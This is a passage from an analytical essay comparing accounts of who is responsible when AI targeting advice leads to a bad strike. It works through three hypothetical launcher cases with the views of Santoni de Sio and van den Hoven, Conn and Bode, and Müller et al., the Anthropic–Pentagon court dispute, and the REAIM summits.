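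The case for holding commanders responsible is strongest when an operator has only 20 seconds to review each recommendation. An operator working at that speed gets through 180 an hour. Allowing ten minutes for each would cut that to 6, so the headquarters would need 30 times as many operators or would have to accept far fewer targets. A commander, unlike an operator, can often make that choice.

Making the commander answer for everything works badly when the weight is too low. A commander who never saw the number can be made to explain the strike, but can honestly say only that the system recommended it. Meanwhile, the engineer who entered 5 has no particular reason to do anything differently next time. This arrangement guarantees that someone is held responsible, but often that person couldn't have prevented the error.

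### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) answered Sparrow's claim that nobody could be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. A military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and limits each one's freedom to act. Schulzke argues that if a machine operates inside that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for its actions. The argument applies at least as well to software that only advises.

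A rule that holds only the commander responsible can miss people at fault both above and below the commander. When a map is out of date, the office that failed to maintain it is at fault, but so may be the officials who knew that records were becoming outdated and left the office understaffed.

Describing responsibility as shared leaves unclear what each person should have done. If the office, the officials and the commander all share responsibility for the map, each can assume another will check it, which is how the problem of many hands begins. The chain of command also doesn't include everyone involved. A commander can relieve a careless analyst of duty but can't give orders to a company's engineer, whose obligations come from a contract that the commander may never have read.

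Power also affects how responsibility is divided. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014) argues that the people involved with a robotic system continually negotiate who counts as responsible for it. If so, an army that waits until after a bad strike to divide responsibility gives the most powerful parties a chance to negotiate their way out of it, and a junior operator is poorly placed to resist. Armies therefore need to settle each party's duties in advance, before anyone has a motive to avoid blame.

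### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a potent drug may fail the first requirement, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to software and its users taken together, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

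The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The system must give the right answer in the present case, and its answer must also have been different if the facts had been different. In one example, a program told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have identified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

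All three launcher cases fail this test. The old map doesn't track the facts, and it would have failed even if the block had been empty, since families could have moved in without changing the record. With the low weight, the system tracks the facts but not the commander's reasons. When the operator has 20 seconds, the necessary picture exists but can't affect the recommendation because nobody has time to look at it.

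The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who know they will answer for it but overestimate what it can do. This creates a responsibility gap because the people who understand the weapon are not the ones who accept responsibility for its use.

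The low weight fits this description closely. The engineer knows the value is 5 but thinks of it as a technical setting, while the commander accepts responsibility for strikes but has never heard of the weight. The condition is stricter than requiring that an investigator can trace each outcome to some person, because naming the engineer or the commander afterwards would not satisfy it.

Responsibility can also be traced back in time. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, pilots should check in advance, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who neglects this can be responsible for a later collision even if, by then, the system left no way to avoid it. But pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them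 fails, responsibility moves to that person. Designers must not make the pilot's checks impossible or unduly difficult.

By this reasoning, the officer who set the pace in the 20-second case is responsible, though an experienced analyst who knew the pace in advance and said nothing might also deserve some criticism.

The account offers little basis for judging whether the system's goals are good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. This seems acceptable in a theory of blame, since the commander is plainly culpable.

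*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons point to a best option, or at least to a tie, but often they do neither. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better without thinking them exactly equal. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and usually it wouldn't.

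Striking now and waiting may be related in the same way, but a scoring program can't represent that. The two options tie at 54 points when the weight is 6. If the weight rises to 6.1, waiting leads by 53.9 to 53.4 and the screen shows a clear ranking, even though no person's reasons need have changed nearly that much.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but describes two ways people might decide such cases. They might arbitrarily adopt a more precise standard, which is roughly what an engineer does by typing in a weight. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang argues, they might commit to one option and so give themselves a reason to choose it. If Chang is right, there is a case for showing the commander that the options are close without ranking them, because a commander can make such a commitment and defend it later.

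Kozlovski also discusses a manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited system with a hidden bias. The manager can explain why they trusted the system but not why the applicant was rejected, so they are only passing on its recommendation. A commander who doesn't know the weight is in the same position. More explanation would help, although Kozlovski quotes a later warning from Santoni de Sio that explainable software is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

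### Named duties at every stage

In *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, Conn and Bode (2025) argue that the debate starts too late. People usually ask what happens if a system misidentifies a target, when humans have the least control over it. Conn and Bode would instead ask who allowed its deployment and how responsibility passed from person to person during development and testing.

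They adopt a scheme from IEEE SA's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), the work of a research group at an engineering standards body. It has nine stages:

1. before development, including the reasons for building the system at all
2. research and development
3. procurement
4. testing
5. education, training and fitting the system to its users
6. political and strategic decisions
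7. operational command
8. tactical use
9. review, reuse or retirement

Five other activities continue throughout, including risk assessment, maintenance and the handover of responsibility and knowledge from one group to the next. Someone would be accountable at each stage and identified in documents.

The scheme is most helpful when the operator is overloaded. Conn and Bode ask whether users have had enough training on the interface, can keep up with the information they receive, and understand the system's limits. If not, it may be unreasonable to blame the operator or even the commander, and responsibility may belong to people involved at earlier stages. Testers should notice when a system seems to turn its users into button-pushers, and report it before the system is deployed.

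Conn and Bode also recommend *human readiness levels*, a 1-to-9 scale of how far developers have tested whether people can use a technology as intended. The Pentagon recently adopted a standard for them. A targeting system could perform very well in technical tests and still deserve a low rating if its users have only 20 seconds to find a mistake.

Under the scheme, investigators asking about the low weight would go to whoever wrote the requirement and whoever accepted the test results. Responsibility for the map is harder to assign because the record went out of date after testing, and the database may belong to an agency that had no part in building the system. Maintenance is one of the continuing activities, but it covers the record only if somebody decided that the database was part of the system.

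Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) says people still disagree about what the "lifecycle" of a military AI system is, which leads to fundamentally different approaches to responsibility. Some contributors may not even know they are part of the lifecycle because, as Conn and Bode note, researchers and commercial developers may not anticipate that anyone will use their programs in weapons.

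They also accept that holding people from the early stages accountable may require new law. Until then, an army could name someone for every stage without holding any of them accountable. A list with nine stages can also produce the confusion that worries Holland Michel, unless each name comes with a specific duty. "Confirms every three months that buildings near listed targets have a current record of residents" would give an investigator something to check, while "responsible for data" would be too vague.

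### The integrator as a separate party

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people around a military AI system into developers, integrators and users. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but much of its argument also applies to targeting. In a 2025 draft, Müller and colleagues observe that when something goes wrong, people commonly blame either "design faults" or "user error". Integrators, who connect developers and users, go unnoticed as long as they do their job well.

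One of their examples, which involves no AI, is a 2025 group chat on Signal, a messaging app. Senior American officials were discussing a coming attack on Yemen and accidentally included a journalist, because an official's phone had saved the journalist's number under someone else's name. The encryption worked and nobody hacked the chat. The officials had used a consumer app in a military decision, and nobody had the job of asking whether the app was suitable.

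The out-of-date map is a similar failure. The software may have ranked the options correctly from the data it received, and the operator may have used it as instructed, but whoever connected the database to the ranking software did not display the record's age. Treating integrators as a separate party draws attention to this step, which people can easily miss when arguing over whether the machine or the human was at fault.

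Müller and colleagues give integrators ten areas of work. In their example of an off-the-shelf language model, the integrator first asks whether anyone can use the model responsibly for this purpose. If the project goes ahead, the integrator records the model's inputs and outputs, trains users in what it can't do, checks its output with independent systems and provides a way to shut it down.

But integrators may not have the power to do all this. Müller and colleagues warn that politicians and senior officers can overrule integrators, or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and that integrators may respond by keeping quiet. If an integrator reports that nobody can check a target in 20 seconds and a general ignores the report, blaming the integrator for the resulting strike would create a new scapegoat.

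This objection applies less to a company such as Palantir, which has far more bargaining power than an individual consultant. The label "integrator" also covers people with very different jobs, including project managers, lawyers and interface experts, and one person can belong to more than one group. It therefore seems better to attach duties to particular tasks, such as connecting a database or changing a threshold, than to the title.

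### How the answers compare

| | Out-of-date map | Weight too low | 20 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander answers for everything | Commander, even if nobody disclosed the record's age | Commander, even if the weight was hidden | Commander |
| Shared along the chain | Database office, its superiors and the commander, in unclear shares | Engineer, the official who accepted the system, and the commander | Operator, commander and those who set staffing |
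| Tracking and tracing | Whoever knew that records went stale and that they would answer for it | Possibly nobody, if the engineer and commander each knew only half | Whoever set the pace knowing that it prevented checks |
| Named duties | The person assigned to maintain the data, if the scheme includes the database | Those who approved the requirement and the tests | Those who approved the training and the tests with users |
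| Integrator as separate party | Whoever connected the database without showing dates | Whoever configured the weight, or failed to tell users about it | The commander, if the integrator gave a warning |

The most informative entry is "possibly nobody", because it describes a condition that the army could have discovered before the strike. If no one both understands what the weight does and expects to answer for it, the system is not ready for use, and a person who deploys it without asking has made a mistake that investigators can identify. Tracing is most useful as a test for this condition. Assigning named duties is a practical way to pass the test, because someone then has to find such a person before the system is used.

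A reasonable division would give each duty to the person best able to prevent the error, and require that person to tell the next one what risk remains. For the map, the database office would keep the record current, the integrator would display its date, and the commander would decide how old a record may be before a strike has to wait. An engineer could propose a weight on civilian deaths, but a commander or a more senior authority would have to approve the trade-off it sets between civilian lives and destroyed launchers. Whoever sets the number of targets per hour would have to show that operators can check that many.

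Disclosure can then shift responsibility, but only to someone able to act on it. A designer can do this by telling a commander that a system is unreliable in towns. But if the designer knows that the buyer intends to use the system in towns, putting that warning on page 200 of a manual mostly protects the company. Commanders would keep a heavy burden under this division, including responsibility for choosing to rely on the system at all, but they would no longer take the blame for people who withheld what they knew.

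### May designers limit how armies use their systems?

If designers share responsibility for what happens, it seems natural for them to be able to refuse some uses. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the limits of such refusals. Mills (2026), in *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*, reports that Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that this created unacceptable uncertainty in its operations and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued in March 2026.

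On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but the government could not punish the company for refusing, for example by telling military contractors to end unrelated business with it.

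On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result and upheld the label. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarizes the court as accepting that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California, so its decision did not directly overturn Lin's, but it left the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts in place as of late September.

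One reason to let designers set limits is that a model's maker has usually seen more of its failures than any buyer has. Another is fairness, since a company with no say in how an army uses its product can hardly bear much blame for that use. The case against is that elected governments, unlike AI companies, answer to voters for how they fight. An army that buys from five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, could also have trouble planning a campaign.

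Both sides have a point, and the type of limit matters. A warning that a model often mislabels occupied buildings is evidence that commanders need, and a government that punished a company for giving it would make its own strikes less safe. A moral refusal is more like a doctor declining to perform a procedure that a colleague can still carry out. Timing also matters, because an army can plan around a limit it accepted before signing a contract, but not around a company that might withdraw its model halfway through an operation.

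Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have affected the launcher case, since a commander approves the strike and the system isn't an autonomous weapon. A company could enforce both limits and still supply a model that gives too little weight to the residents' lives. A designer's duty to disclose how its system weighs lives therefore probably matters more to the quality of the system's advice than the right to refuse certain customers or uses.

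### What states have agreed

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, is the main international forum for these questions outside the United Nations. Its texts are not legally binding. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul says that humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and that they cannot transfer responsibility or accountability to machines.

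The Blueprint doesn't say how much of that responsibility belongs to designers, operators or commanders. Müller and colleagues criticise it as "end-point-oriented" because it describes the outcomes states want without telling developers, integrators or users how to achieve them. A government that endorses it could hold the commander responsible for everything or assign duties at all nine stages.

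REAIM's Global Commission (GC REAIM), an expert body led by the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, went into more detail in its *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025). The report favours building responsibility into systems from the design stage onwards, which puts it closest to the life-cycle approach. This is unsurprising, since Van den Hoven was one of the commissioners and Conn and Bode were among the expert advisers. The commission can only advise, so its report does not bind any state.

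Support among governments has weakened. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the call to action at the first summit in The Hague. Israel attended but did not sign. About 60 endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, which affirmed human responsibility and encouraged clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.
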